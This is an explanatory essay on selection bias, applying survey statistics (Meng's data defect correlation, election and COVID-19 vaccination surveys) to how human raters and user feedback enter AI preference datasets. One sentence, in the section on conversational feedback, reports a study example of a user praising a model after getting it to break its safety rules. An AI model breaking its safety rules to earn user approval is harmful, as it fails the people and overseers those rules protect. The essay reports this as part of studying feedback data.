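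Michael Bailey proposed rebuilding polling theory around Meng's equation. Commenting on his article, Roderick Little objected that ρ must change with population size, an objection that applies directly to Meng's law. According to Ricottone's notes, Little's alternative formula makes the error depend on sample size instead of population size. Bailey's version also depends less on the national population than Meng's law does. Ricottone, in *A New Paradigm for Polling*, summarises it as saying that a pollster who contacts people at random should count only those contacted as the population, so that f is their response rate. If 100,000 people are invited and 1,000 answer, a ρ of 0.005 still means an error of 2.5 points, but this is only 1.6 standard errors.

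Bailey replied to some of his critics in the comments under *Survey Statistics*, writing that every pollster recognises that whether people respond may depend on what their answer would be, so pollsters should stop using models that assume it doesn't. That is a good argument for studying selection, but it doesn't show whether ρ or relative participation is more stable.

The benefit of collecting more data also depends on the assumption. If a developer quadruples the number of raters from a fixed population and coverage remains small, the standard error falls by half. If ρ stays the same, the bias also falls by half, so the estimate misses by as many standard errors as before. If relative participation stays the same, the bias does not change, so the miss doubles when measured in standard errors. Intervals that excluded the truth before still exclude it under either assumption.

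Hiring more raters through the same channel should therefore leave the bias about the same, unless the mix of people changes as the pool grows. The first volunteers might be AI enthusiasts and later recruits more like the general public, which would reduce the bias. A recruitment drive could also increase it by bringing in a higher proportion of enthusiasts.

### A 1 percent survey or records on 80 percent

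The ratio of participation rates between groups cannot stay fixed as a dataset grows to cover most of a population, because no group's rate can exceed 100 percent. If a dataset covers 80 percent of a population split evenly between responses A and B, and everyone missing from it prefers B, then 62.5 percent of the people in it prefer A, an error of 12.5 points. This is the largest error possible at that coverage. A dataset covering half the population or less could be wrong by 50 points.

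A large biased dataset can therefore give a more accurate average than a small careful one. Meng compares a survey that contacts 1 percent of a population at random and gets a 60 percent response with administrative records on 80 percent of the same population. The survey covers 0.6 percent of the population, so it leaves out about 166 people for each one it includes. The records leave out 0.25 people for each one they include. The ratio is about 663, and its square root is about 26. The records give the more accurate average as long as their ρ is less than about 26 times the survey's.

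To compare the records with a random sample, Meng takes the 231,557,000 eligible American voters of 2016 as the population. A simple random sample would typically have a ρ of about 0.000052. He supposes that nonresponse makes this five times larger, or 0.00026. The records are then more accurate if their ρ is below 0.0068, and every value he found in the state election data was below that limit. If the records covered only 50 percent of the population, the limit would fall to 0.0034. Many of the election values were about that size or larger, so he would no longer be confident in the records.

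The survey and the records have similar errors in percentage points. If opinion is evenly split, the survey's error is 0.17 points. Records with a ρ of 0.005 would have an error of 0.13 points at 80 percent coverage and 0.25 points at 50 percent.

Meng's figure is favorable to the survey because it implies hardly any nonresponse bias. A ρ of 0.00026 means that 60.2 percent of A's supporters respond when contacted, compared with 59.8 percent of everyone else. If the rates were 62 and 58 percent instead, the survey would put A at 51.7 percent, and its 1.4 million responses would be about as accurate as a random sample of 900.

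He also argues that if people are missing from the records for much the same reasons as from the survey, the factor of 26 makes the records the safer choice. This assumes that similar reasons mean a similar ρ. They could equally mean a similar gap in participation, with the records covering 82 percent of A's supporters and 78 percent of everyone else. The records would then put A at 51.3 percent and be about as accurate as a random sample of 1,600 people. They would still be more accurate than the survey, but the survey's error would be only a third larger than theirs, not 26 times larger. If the records covered 85 and 75 percent of the two groups, they would put A at 53.1 percent and the survey would be more accurate.

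A preference dataset could reach such coverage if its target population were small. A company that wants to know which responses its 500 support staff prefer might well get 400 of them to judge.

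## Three surveys whose true answers became known

Officials count the votes after an election, and in 2021 American health authorities counted the COVID-19 vaccine doses given. Statisticians have used both counts to measure the errors in large surveys and to study what caused them.

### The 2016 election, state by state

Meng took his figure of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters from the 2016 Cooperative Election Study, an online survey that the polling firm YouGov runs for a team of political scientists. Most respondents belong to panels that anyone can join. YouGov invites panel members chosen to match a list that resembles the adult population.

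Because the survey covers adults, many of whom don't vote, Meng tried three versions of the data: all 64,600 respondents, the same people weighted by whether they said they would vote, and the 35,829 who had voted according to public records. The patterns were similar in all three, and he used the confirmed voters to calculate ρ. For each state and Washington, D.C., he subtracted Trump's official share from Trump's share in the survey, then divided this error by the other two factors in the identity. He left out the survey's own weights to measure the defect in the raw sample.

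Almost all of the 51 values were negative. The confirmed voters were about one in 3,800 of the 137 million people who voted. At that coverage, an average ρ of −0.0045, the more exact figure Chooi quotes, means the raw data understated Trump's share by about 14 points. The data understated his share everywhere except Washington, D.C., where Hillary Clinton won more than 90 percent of the vote.

Clinton's average ρ was close to zero because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The survey overstated her share in Republican states, understated it in Democratic states and came close in swing states. The usual 95 percent confidence interval contained her true share in only 26 of the 51 places. Trump's interval contained his true share only in Washington, Hawaii and Vermont, and barely did so there.

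Those three places had the smallest turnouts of any that Clinton won. Elsewhere, the more people voted, the further Trump's result tended to lie outside the interval. That fits Meng's law of large populations, but it also fits the surveys missing by a similar amount in every state.

Some of the −0.005 may come from people who did respond. Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’* describes the bias in the 2016 polls as a tendency of Trump voters either not to respond or to call themselves undecided. A Trump voter who answers "undecided" is in the data but lowers Trump's measured share. Meng's calculation assumes that respondents reported their preferences honestly, so it attributes the error from such answers to who took part.

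### Borrowing ρ for the 2024 election

Meng proposed using the 2016 values to judge how wrong the 2020 polls might be, provided that the 2020 election was no more volatile than the one in 2016. According to the Harvard Gazette, Michael Isakov and Shiro Kuriwaki used the 2016 errors to correctly predict that the 2020 polls would be overconfident. In a June 2026 preprint, Chooi applied the idea to the 2024 edition of the same survey, which had 60,000 respondents.

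YouGov had matched these respondents to adults drawn from a large Census Bureau survey, looking for the panel member most similar to each adult in traits such as gender and race. The matching did not remove the bias against Trump, and the average ρ for Trump among confirmed voters was −0.0030. The survey's published weights can't be used to judge a forecast made before the election, because its staff calculated them afterwards and included the official result among the weighting targets. Chooi therefore used unweighted data, as Meng had.

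Part of the apparent improvement in ρ, from −0.0045 to −0.0030, may reflect the size of the dataset. Among all respondents in 2024, ρ was −0.0044 and the typical error in a state was 13 points. Among confirmed voters, ρ was a third smaller, but the typical error was 12 points. There are fewer confirmed voters than respondents, so the same error gives a smaller ρ.

Chooi's correction subtracts the error that the 2016 correlation would predict:

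corrected share = raw share − (average ρ in 2016) × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Every quantity on the right-hand side is available before election day. Chooi estimated the sampling fraction f by dividing the number of respondents in each state by the expected number of votes, which is the state's eligible population in 2024 multiplied by its turnout rate in 2016. The standard deviation σ comes from the respondents' answers. This correction reduced the typical error for Trump to 5 points, compared with 9 for the survey's post-election weights.

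This is good evidence that the bias persisted, but not that ρ is the quantity that stays constant. The raw survey was about 14 points too low in 2016, and adding 14 points to the 2024 result would have worked nearly as well.

Trump was also a candidate in both elections, which is an obvious reason for the bias to recur. Even so, the correlations matched less closely among confirmed voters, for whom the 2016 correlation was 1.5 times the 2024 one. A correction limited to confirmed voters would have overshot by about 6 points but still halved the error.

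Chooi's effective sample sizes of 12 to 22 random respondents per state (27 in West Virginia, according to the full list) need more careful interpretation because they reflect both biased selection and a mismatch between two populations. Chooi compared the answers of all respondents, including people who did not vote, with the official shares among people who did. Across all states, 13.2 percent of the raw answers were "Other", "Won't vote" or "Not sure", and these answers lower both main candidates' shares. That may be why Kamala Harris's ρ was near zero among all respondents but positive among confirmed voters. The uncommitted answers could have lowered her share about as much as selection raised it.

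The mismatch does not explain why Trump's effective sample sizes are so small. Among confirmed voters, the typical error is still 12 points, about what a random sample of only 17 people would produce. Chooi also counted all 2,999 people who answered "I'm not sure" as Trump supporters, and the survey still understated his share across the states.

Chooi calculates that an effective sample size of 1,000 in Pennsylvania would require about 130,000 respondents there, more than twice as many as the whole national survey had. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that ρ stays the same as the sample grows. If Trump's supporters remained less likely to take part by the same proportion, 130,000 respondents would give about as much information as the survey's 2,503 Pennsylvania respondents did, which is equivalent to 18 randomly chosen ones.

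### Three counts of the vaccinated

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys that asked American adults in 2021 whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group worked with Facebook to run the largest. The Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse survey, and the polling firm Ipsos ran a much smaller one for the news site Axios.

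Bradley and colleagues used the number of first doses that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recorded for adults as the true figure. Because states often reported late, the researchers used the 26 May 2021 version of the data, which included corrections to the counts for earlier dates. Such corrections could change the initial figure by about 5 percent, so the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that the official count was 5 or 10 percent too high or too low.

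| | Axios–Ipsos | Census Household Pulse | Delphi–Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | about 1,000 a wave | about 75,000 a wave | about 250,000 a week |
| Source of respondents | Standing panel recruited by post | Addresses with a known mobile number or email | Active Facebook users |
| Traits used in weighting | Age, gender, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income; party in 6 of 11 waves | Age, sex, state, race, education, household size | Age, gender, state, other attributes known to Facebook |
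| Overestimate in mid-May (points) | 4.2 | 14 | 17 |
| Overestimate if the official count is off by 5% (points) | 1–7 | 11–17 | 14–20 |
| Approximate worth in random respondents | 140 | 12 | 8 |

The last row is σ² divided by the squared error, where σ² is calculated with somewhat more than half of adults vaccinated. It agrees with Bradley and colleagues' estimate that the Facebook survey's effective size was below 10 in April. Their draft gave 20, which the survey's operators disputed. The Facebook survey's confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a graph of the results.

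The intervals of the Axios–Ipsos survey contained the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves, but its error in May was large enough that 1,000 answers gave an estimate only about as accurate as a random sample of 140 would. That equivalent sample size is very uncertain, because if the official count was off by 5 percent, it could be as low as 50 or higher than the actual sample size. Being small does not make a survey accurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

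The three surveys differed more in how they recruited people than the table shows. Ipsos recruits its panel by writing to a random sample of postal addresses, and gives a tablet and internet access to people who have neither. The Census Bureau also starts from a list of addresses, but it can contact only the 81 percent of households for which it has a mobile number or email address. It invites about a million people in each wave, and fewer than one in ten answer. Facebook draws a random sample of its users every day, which leaves out everyone who doesn't use Facebook.

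Bradley and colleagues suggest that the key factor is the stage at which a survey stops being random. For the Facebook and Census surveys, this probably happens at the start, when people without an account or contact details drop out of a population of about 255 million adults. For Axios–Ipsos, it may happen only when half of the roughly 2,000 invited panel members don't answer. Under the law of large populations, the same ρ is multiplied by about 16,000 in a population of 255 million and by 45 in one of 2,000. This comparison makes Ipsos look somewhat better than it should, because its panel members also chose whether to join the panel.

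### Why weighting on race and education was not enough

The Facebook survey had too many graduates and too many white respondents. In late March, 21 percent of its weighted sample had no education beyond high school, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Black adults made up 6 percent of the sample and 12 percent of the population. In the Census survey, reported vaccination rates rose with education, from 39 percent among people with a high school education to 67 percent among those with a postgraduate degree.

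These figures allow a rough check on how much the two imbalances mattered. Applying the Census survey's vaccination rates to the Facebook sample's mix of education, and then to the true mix, gives a difference of about 3 points. The same calculation for race gives about half a point. The Facebook survey overstated vaccination by 11 points at the time, so neither trait accounts for most of the error. (The Census survey's rates were themselves too high, which makes this only an approximation.)

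Statisticians did correct the Census survey for both traits. Its raw sample was even less representative on education than Facebook's, with only 14 percent in the high school group. Weighting raised that share to the correct 39 percent, but the survey still overstated vaccination by 14 points in mid-May. Weighting on education doesn't help if the less-educated people who respond to a government text message are more likely to be vaccinated than those who ignore it.

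Bradley and colleagues suspect that political party and rural residence explain part of the remaining error. Both are related to vaccination, and party is also related to whether people answer surveys. Neither of the large surveys asked about party or weighted on any area smaller than a state. Weighting on party would have been difficult anyway, because the Census Bureau is not allowed to ask about political preference and there is no undisputed figure for the party balance of all adults.

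The heavy weights also increased the Census survey's random error, from that of an unweighted sample of 75,000 people to that of one of about 16,000. This widened its intervals, but in almost every wave they were still too narrow to include the official figure.

To compare the effects of weighting and recruitment, Bradley and colleagues reweighted the Axios–Ipsos answers from late March using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey largely did. The error rose by 1 point, leaving the estimate 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. The choice of weights therefore cannot explain most of the difference between the two surveys. Removing the 21 respondents to whom Ipsos had supplied internet access raised the estimate by half a point, a large effect for 2 percent of the sample but far too small to explain the gap.

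### What else the correlation measures

The other difference between the surveys was the question. The Facebook and Census surveys asked people whether they had had a vaccine, while Axios–Ipsos asked whether they personally knew anyone who had. People could answer yes for themselves, for a close relative or for somebody else, or answer no.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, whose group ran the Facebook survey, point out in their 2021 reply that this wording could reduce false claims of vaccination. Some unvaccinated people may be embarrassed to say no, and others tend to agree with whatever a survey asks. On the Axios–Ipsos question, they can answer yes without saying they had a dose themselves. Reinhart and Tibshirani call this one of many possibilities and say that only an experiment with both wordings could settle it.

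Their argument is fair, because the two surveys with large errors shared a question as well as a weakness in recruitment. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate false answers from biased selection, and ρ includes both because it is calculated from the total error. Bradley and colleagues accept that ρ is then not strictly a correlation between responding and being vaccinated, but reply that the effective sample size remains valid because it depends only on the size of the error. They are right, but the surveys' operators can't use it to decide whether to recruit different people or rewrite the question.

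In their reply, Reinhart and Tibshirani also dispute what the growing errors mean. All three surveys were within a few points of the official figure in January 2021, but their errors grew through the spring. Some of this growth was unavoidable, because even a very skewed sample can't overstate vaccination by much when almost nobody has had a vaccine. Reinhart and Tibshirani's example of two groups with fixed response rates showed that ρ can rise for the same reason, and Bradley and colleagues agree that a rising ρ does not prove that the response mechanism changed.

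The cause made little difference, though, to anyone who used the survey to measure progress. The Facebook survey's designers had recommended it for comparisons over time because they expected its biases to stay roughly constant over short periods and cancel out. Between January and May the biases did not cancel out, and the survey overstated the rise in vaccination by more than 10 points.

### Weekly changes, group differences and rankings

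Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, tested how well the same Facebook survey measured quantities other than the overall vaccination rate. They also looked at the survey's Indian edition, which was run by a different university and collected about 25,000 answers a week.

The survey was less accurate in India than in the United States. Between May and September 2021, it typically overstated first-dose vaccination by 39 points compared with the government's records, so a week's answers were only as accurate as a random sample of two people. Only 40 percent of Indian adults were active Facebook users, and about three quarters of those were men. Even after weighting, 74 percent of the sample had at least a college education, compared with 13 percent of adults in the census. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people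 a week was as accurate as a random sample of nine, and its estimates were still 16 points too high even though the people were initially selected at random.

The Indian figures also show why ρ is a poor way to compare surveys with different coverage. The typical ρ was 0.0040 in India and 0.0079 in the United States, from which Yang and colleagues infer that selection was more biased in the United States. But India's error was 39 points, while the typical American error in this comparison was 16. If 40 percent of people are vaccinated, an error of 39 points means that vaccinated people are nearly six times as likely as others to be in the data, and an error of 16 points means that they are about twice as likely. By that measure India's sample was far more skewed, and its ρ was smaller because the survey reached a much smaller share of the population.

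The survey measured weekly changes in the vaccination rate much more accurately than the rate itself. In the United States, its typical error for the weekly change was 0.7 percentage points, which gave it an effective sample size of about 10,000, compared with 15 for the rate. In India, the effective sample sizes were about 1,900 and 2.

These results are compatible with the finding that errors grew over time. The official American rate rose from about 15 to 60 percent in the 14 weeks that Yang and colleagues studied, or about 3.2 points a week. An error of 0.7 points is more than a fifth of that. It corresponds to a large effective sample size only because random samples measure weekly change so imprecisely. Two separate random samples of 1,000 people would typically miss the change by about 2 points. Random errors tend to cancel over many weeks, but an error that usually runs in the same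 direction accumulates. Over 14 weeks, 0.7 points a week adds up to about 10 points.

The survey was therefore useful for detecting changes in the pace of vaccination, which is close to its original purpose of detecting sudden rises in COVID-19 symptoms in particular places. Yang and colleagues ran a statistical test for abrupt changes on both the survey and the CDC's records for 2021. They found four periods of change in each, and all four overlapped. In both, vaccination sped up from late February and then slowed in three steps in April and May.

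Estimates of differences between groups were also more accurate than estimates of overall rates. The survey correctly found that women were more likely than men to be vaccinated, though it understated the gap by about 3 points. Its estimate of the gap was about as accurate as one from a random sample of 2,000 people, while its estimate of the overall rate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of 7. Part of the bias affected men and women equally, so it canceled out when one group's rate was subtracted from the other's.

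Yang and colleagues report another large gain for vaccine hesitancy, which no official record measures. They adjusted the survey's estimate using the relationship between hesitancy and vaccination, and its effective size rose from 13 to about 7,900. This is weaker evidence than the rest because they had no true figure to check against and took their benchmark from a model of the Axios–Ipsos answers. The large surveys could disagree widely where no official count exists. In late March, the Facebook and Census surveys differed by 8.5 points on average in their state estimates of willingness to be vaccinated.

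Reinhart and Tibshirani's strongest case is the ranking of states, which a government might use to decide where to send help. Bradley and colleagues compared the surveys' rankings with the CDC's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The Facebook survey's correlation rose from 0.31 in March 2021 to 0.78 in May. Its ranking improved, even though its error in the national rate had grown, because the states' true rates had moved further apart.

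Valerie Bradley told the Harvard Gazette that officials who relied on the large surveys might send billions of dollars to the wrong communities. That was a reasonable fear in March, since a correlation of 0.31 implies that many states were in the wrong order. But a national survey of 1,000 people has about 20 respondents per state, too few to rank them correctly either. By May, the Facebook survey showed fairly well which states were behind, although its estimates of how many people in them were vaccinated were very inaccurate. By analogy, a rater pool could misjudge how much the public likes several AI systems and still rank them correctly if it misjudged them all by similar amounts.

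## How people come to be in a preference dataset

The large vaccination surveys probably stopped being random at the first step, which excluded people without an account or contact details. Preference datasets can lose people at that step and at several later ones. A judgement about two AI responses reaches a reward model only if someone can use the right platform, joins it, passes any test, takes the task, has a prompt to judge, gives an answer and gets past the developer's filters. These steps together are the rater pool's selection mechanism.

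### Seven steps from the population to the training file

| Step | Who or what drops out | How that could depend on the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People without the product, the platform or the language | Someone who dislikes the way chatbots write may never open an account |
| Joining | People who could sign up and don't | AI enthusiasts may like long, confident answers more than others do |
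| Screening | Candidates who fail a test | The test may reward agreement with the developer's own rankings |
| Accepting the task | Raters who pass over a job or ignore a request to rate | People may avoid topics on which they expect to dislike both answers |
| Choosing the prompt | Questions that nobody asks | People tend to ask for what they expect the system to do well |
| Answering | Skipped pairs and ties | People with strong feelings may be readier to click |
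| Quality filters | Judgements that the developer discards | An unusual opinion can look like a careless one |

The last column lists possibilities, and the evidence for several of them is thin. Each of the seven steps has a ratio, which is the share of response A's supporters who get through divided by the share of everyone else who does, counting only those who reached that step. Multiplying the seven ratios gives the ratio of the two groups' overall participation rates.

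If people who prefer A are 5 percent more likely than others to get through each of the seven steps, they are 1.05⁷, or about 1.41, times as likely to end up in the data. In an evenly split population, the dataset would then show 58.5 percent preferring A, making it about as accurate as a random sample of 35 people. A developer looking at any one step would probably consider a 5 percent difference harmless. This calculation is an inference from survey theory, not a published finding about rater pools.

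Skews can also cancel each other out. If AI enthusiasts are more likely to apply but also more likely to fail a screening test, the final pool may be closer to the public than the applicants were. Readers can't tell from the finished dataset whether this happened.

### InstructGPT's forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed account of the paid workers OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI, after a four-part screening test.

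Candidates first flagged sensitive passages, and OpenAI's researchers measured how often the flags matched their own. Candidates then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings. Next, candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored the replies out of 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could cover many demographic groups but could not legally hire people by group.

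The researchers made the final choice subjectively. They used soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. (Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that OpenAI selected raters who agreed with each other, but the test measured agreement with the researchers.)

The ranking part selects people by their preferences, which are what the dataset is meant to measure. A modest difference in taste can have a large effect on who passes. Suppose this part had 100 comparisons and strictly required candidates to agree with the researchers on at least 75. A candidate who agrees with them 80 percent of the time would have about a 91 percent chance of passing, and one who agrees 70 percent of the time would have about a 16 percent chance. OpenAI's cutoffs were softer and its test had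 other parts, so the real effect was probably smaller.

Testing whether raters agree with researchers helps developers keep mistakes, such as ranking a false summary above a true one, out of the training data. But a careful rater with different taste also disagrees with the researchers, and an agreement score doesn't distinguish a difference in taste from a mistake. The test is easier to defend for summaries than for answers to political or moral questions.

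Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence that screening had little effect on the overall result. They hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the test, and this group preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened contractors. Members of the unscreened group also agreed with each other slightly more often, 77.3 percent of the time compared with 72.6 percent for the screened group.

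This is reassuring only for comparisons with a clear winner. The screened contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, so people with quite different tastes could have agreed that it was better. They might still have disagreed about two good answers to a sensitive prompt. Both groups also came through Upwork or Scale AI, so comparing them can't show the effect of the earlier steps.

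In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of particular contractors. But all five groups had passed the same test, so the experiment does not show how well the models would predict the choices of people who failed it.

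Even OpenAI's description of the pool has a nonresponse problem. The company sent its contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey about their backgrounds, and 19 replied. About three quarters of them were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent and Americans 17 percent, or four, four and three people if 18 answered the nationality question. Lodoen and Orchard say that half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, but the evidence for this is weak if that figure comes from this survey.

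### Who asked the questions

Most of the prompts the contractors judged came from OpenAI's customers, who supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 used to train the reward model. The contractors wrote the rest. Dividing the customers' prompts by the average number each contributed gives about 5,000 customers. About 96 percent of the whole dataset was in English.

For most of the project, customers had to join a waiting list to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI employees supplied the first names, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge biased the customers towards the company's own networks. The prompts came from a website for trying out the models rather than from customers' finished products. The company's network therefore influenced which questions reached the contractors, who were themselves selected through a hiring process.

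OpenAI limited each customer to 200 prompts, which kept a few heavy users from dominating the dataset. It also removed training prompts that contained personally identifiable information. This protects privacy but may leave fewer requests of the kind that tend to include such details, such as help with a letter about a family dispute.

The contractors had instructions to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear or if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Skipping avoids random guesses, but it also means that the judgements on a technical prompt come from people who consider themselves qualified, and they may want more detail than the customer who wrote the prompt.

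The contractors were also not free to judge by their own taste. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, and to reverse that priority in the final evaluations. A contractor following these instructions might choose a response she would not want for herself. If the data are meant to measure what people prefer, her answer can be wrong in the same way as a false answer in a vaccination survey.

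Ouyang and colleagues say that the model learned the preferences of the contractors, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. They do not claim that any of these are the right people to ask.

### Paid raters since 2022

Researchers have commonly screened annotators by agreement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes agreement with other annotators and with experts as the usual criteria. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that raters also need a suitable education and excellent English, and that researchers sometimes promote the raters who agree with them most to a group of "super raters".

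Selecting raters for agreement with other raters favours majority opinion. On a question that splits people 70 to 30, someone in the majority agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for someone in the minority. Developers average agreement over many questions, so nobody will lose the job over one unpopular answer, but a person who is often in the minority will look unreliable even if her views are consistent.

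Companies have also looked for different qualities in raters. According to Lodoen and Orchard, Anthropic selected raters who wrote well, expecting them to also be good judges of which response was more helpful or harmless. They report that Anthropic's raters agreed with one another 63 percent of the time, less often than OpenAI's did. The two companies were therefore likely to learn somewhat different preferences even if they had recruited from the same applicants.

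Filters on a recruitment platform can exclude people before they know that a task exists. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and recruited some of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They used its filters to select people who reported fluent English, had completed at least 10 earlier tasks and had an approval rate of 95 percent or more. These people took a short screening survey about their use of chatbots, and the researchers invited those they approved to the main survey. If a developer applied the same filters to a rating task, newcomers to the platform would never see it.

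Much less is public about the raters behind current systems. Lambert writes in his textbook that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and that collecting this data well is among the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knows of no openly released model whose developers have published all their human preference data and how they collected it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent human collections released for models. Outsiders therefore can't trace a commercial dataset from recruitment to training file the way OpenAI's 2022 account partly allows.

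In a typical purchase, as Lambert describes it, a developer and a data supplier agree on detailed instructions, and the supplier delivers judgements in weekly batches, for example over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and developers can expect to discard a larger share of those early batches because of quality problems. Sometimes a whole dataset goes unused, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data has probably never contributed to a final model.

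Calibration can improve accuracy while narrowing the range of opinion. Discarding early raters' work removes errors caused by misread instructions and careless clicking. But the developer also learns which answers it likes and tells the supplier, so later raters come closer to the developer's view. Whether this matters depends on how the discarded judgements differed from the ones kept, which can be measured if the developer saves them. Researchers have tested the effect of removing inconsistent raters on one dataset, and that result belongs with the other measured differences between pools.

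### Volunteers on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors compare the responses of two AI systems and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Nobody hires the voters or draws them from a list. They have to hear of the site, be curious enough to visit, write a prompt, read both responses and vote. Without such a list, or sampling frame, researchers can't calculate a response rate, and they can't tell from the number of votes what kinds of people cast them.

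People who compare chatbots for fun probably follow AI more closely than the average adult, and may be more likely to work with software. These traits alone don't show which responses they will vote for. They might reward technical detail, or they might be quicker than others to spot a confident mistake.

The votes have an advantage over InstructGPT's comparisons because the person who judges the response also wrote the prompt. She knows what she wanted, whereas a contractor has to infer it from a stranger's wording. But she may also reward a system for agreeing with her. Lambert lists this among the open questions of data collection and traces it to the AI researcher John Schulman, who asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the responses.

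Survey respondents all answer the same question, but Arena voters write their own prompts, so the average reflects both what voters prefer and what they ask. If they ask for more code than the public would, a system that is good at code will gain votes even if voters judge each response as the public would. Weighting voters by age or sex would not correct this unless it also corrected the mix of prompts.

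### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Companies also collect judgements inside their products. ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs up or down, and are sometimes asked to choose between two responses. Lambert notes that some companies train on such choices and others use them only to compare models. Microsoft states that Bing and its Copilot assistant improve continuously from people's interactions. OpenAI had put product feedback into reward models by GPT-4. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, the company combined ChatGPT users' reports of factual errors with further comparisons to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts than its predecessor.

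Unlike a comparison, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response. It shows whether a user liked what she received, but not whether she would have preferred another answer. People who received a different response, or who stopped using the product after a bad one, do not contribute to that rating.

Cooper and Zafiroglu ran their survey in May 2023, when about 15 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, according to surveys. Most adults therefore could not have rated its responses. In their sample, 76 percent had given a thumbs up or down, but this is not a participation rate, because the researchers were looking for people who had submitted feedback. It also doesn't show what share of conversations gets a rating, which is needed to calculate the sampling fraction. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records and relied on what people remembered doing.

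In the survey, people who used ChatGPT often, especially every day, were more likely to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. People who had worked with other AI tools before were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak, with a Cramér's V of about 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Of the 78 respondents who had used none of the feedback features, about a third said they did not know the features existed.

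Not knowing about the rating button causes little bias unless awareness is related to what people like. It may be related here, since people who use a product daily have more chances to notice the button and presumably a higher opinion of the product. Among those who had used the thumbs, 53 percent said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Such people would supply a large share of the ratings, which is a separate problem if they also rate similarly.

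About 78 percent of the respondents were under 35 and 63 percent were men, and Cooper and Zafiroglu stress that the sample does not represent ChatGPT's users or even those who give feedback. The user base has changed a great deal since then. In ChatGPT's first months, about 80 percent of weekly users whose first names could be classified had typically masculine names. By June 2025, typically feminine names were more common, so a gender correction that suited ratings from early 2023 would have been badly out of date by then.

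Users sometimes give feedback in their next message rather than by clicking a button. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined the prompts that led to positive feedback in these messages and found them slightly lower in quality and slightly more toxic than prompts chosen at random. In one example, a user reacts positively after getting a model to break its safety rules. Developers therefore can't simply train a model to repeat whatever earned praise, because users may praise a response for doing something that most people would not want.

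### Songs that listeners chose and songs drawn at random

To measure the bias in voluntary ratings, a researcher needs ratings that people did not volunteer. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes work with LaunchCast, a Yahoo! internet radio station that obtained such ratings in 2006. Listeners could choose to rate the song that was playing from one to five stars, and the station used their ratings to select more songs for them.

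The researchers asked each participant to rate ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000. Participants could play a 30-second clip of each song first. The researchers also extracted the ratings that the same people had already chosen to give songs in that set. The main analysis covers 5,400 people who had at least ten of these earlier ratings.

Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the randomly assigned songs than among the songs listeners chose to rate. A developer who averaged the voluntary ratings would have greatly overestimated how much listeners liked the catalogue.

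The difference comes mainly from which songs received ratings, not from people rating more strictly when a researcher asked. In about 1,700 of the random assignments, the person had already rated the song, and Marlin and colleagues found that the earlier and later ratings agreed well.

Listeners' tastes could have affected which songs were rated in two ways. Listeners had some control over what the station played, so they heard more songs they liked. They also chose which of the songs they heard to rate, and when asked about this, 65 percent of participants said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

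| Opinion of the song | Rate it "very often" | Rate it "often" | Never rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 78% | 12% | 7% |
| Don't like | 64% | 23% | 5% |
| Neutral | 37% | 27% | 2% |
| Like | 73% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Love | 94% | 5% | 0.1% |

These answers differ too little to explain the whole gap. Suppose "very often" means 90 percent of the time, "often" 60, "infrequently" 30 and "very infrequently" 10. The average participant would rate 88 percent of the songs she loves, 78 percent of those she hates and 57 percent of those she is neutral about. Loved songs would be over-represented by a factor of about 1.5 compared with neutral ones and hardly at all compared with hated ones. If high ratings were many times more common among voluntary ratings, most of the gap must come from what the station played.

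That estimate is rough because it rests on invented percentages and people's own reports of their habits, but it suggests where to look in AI products. A user's choice of prompt resembles a listener's influence over her station, because people return to tasks that a system has done well for them. A company's records show a low click rate but not the requests that users have stopped making.

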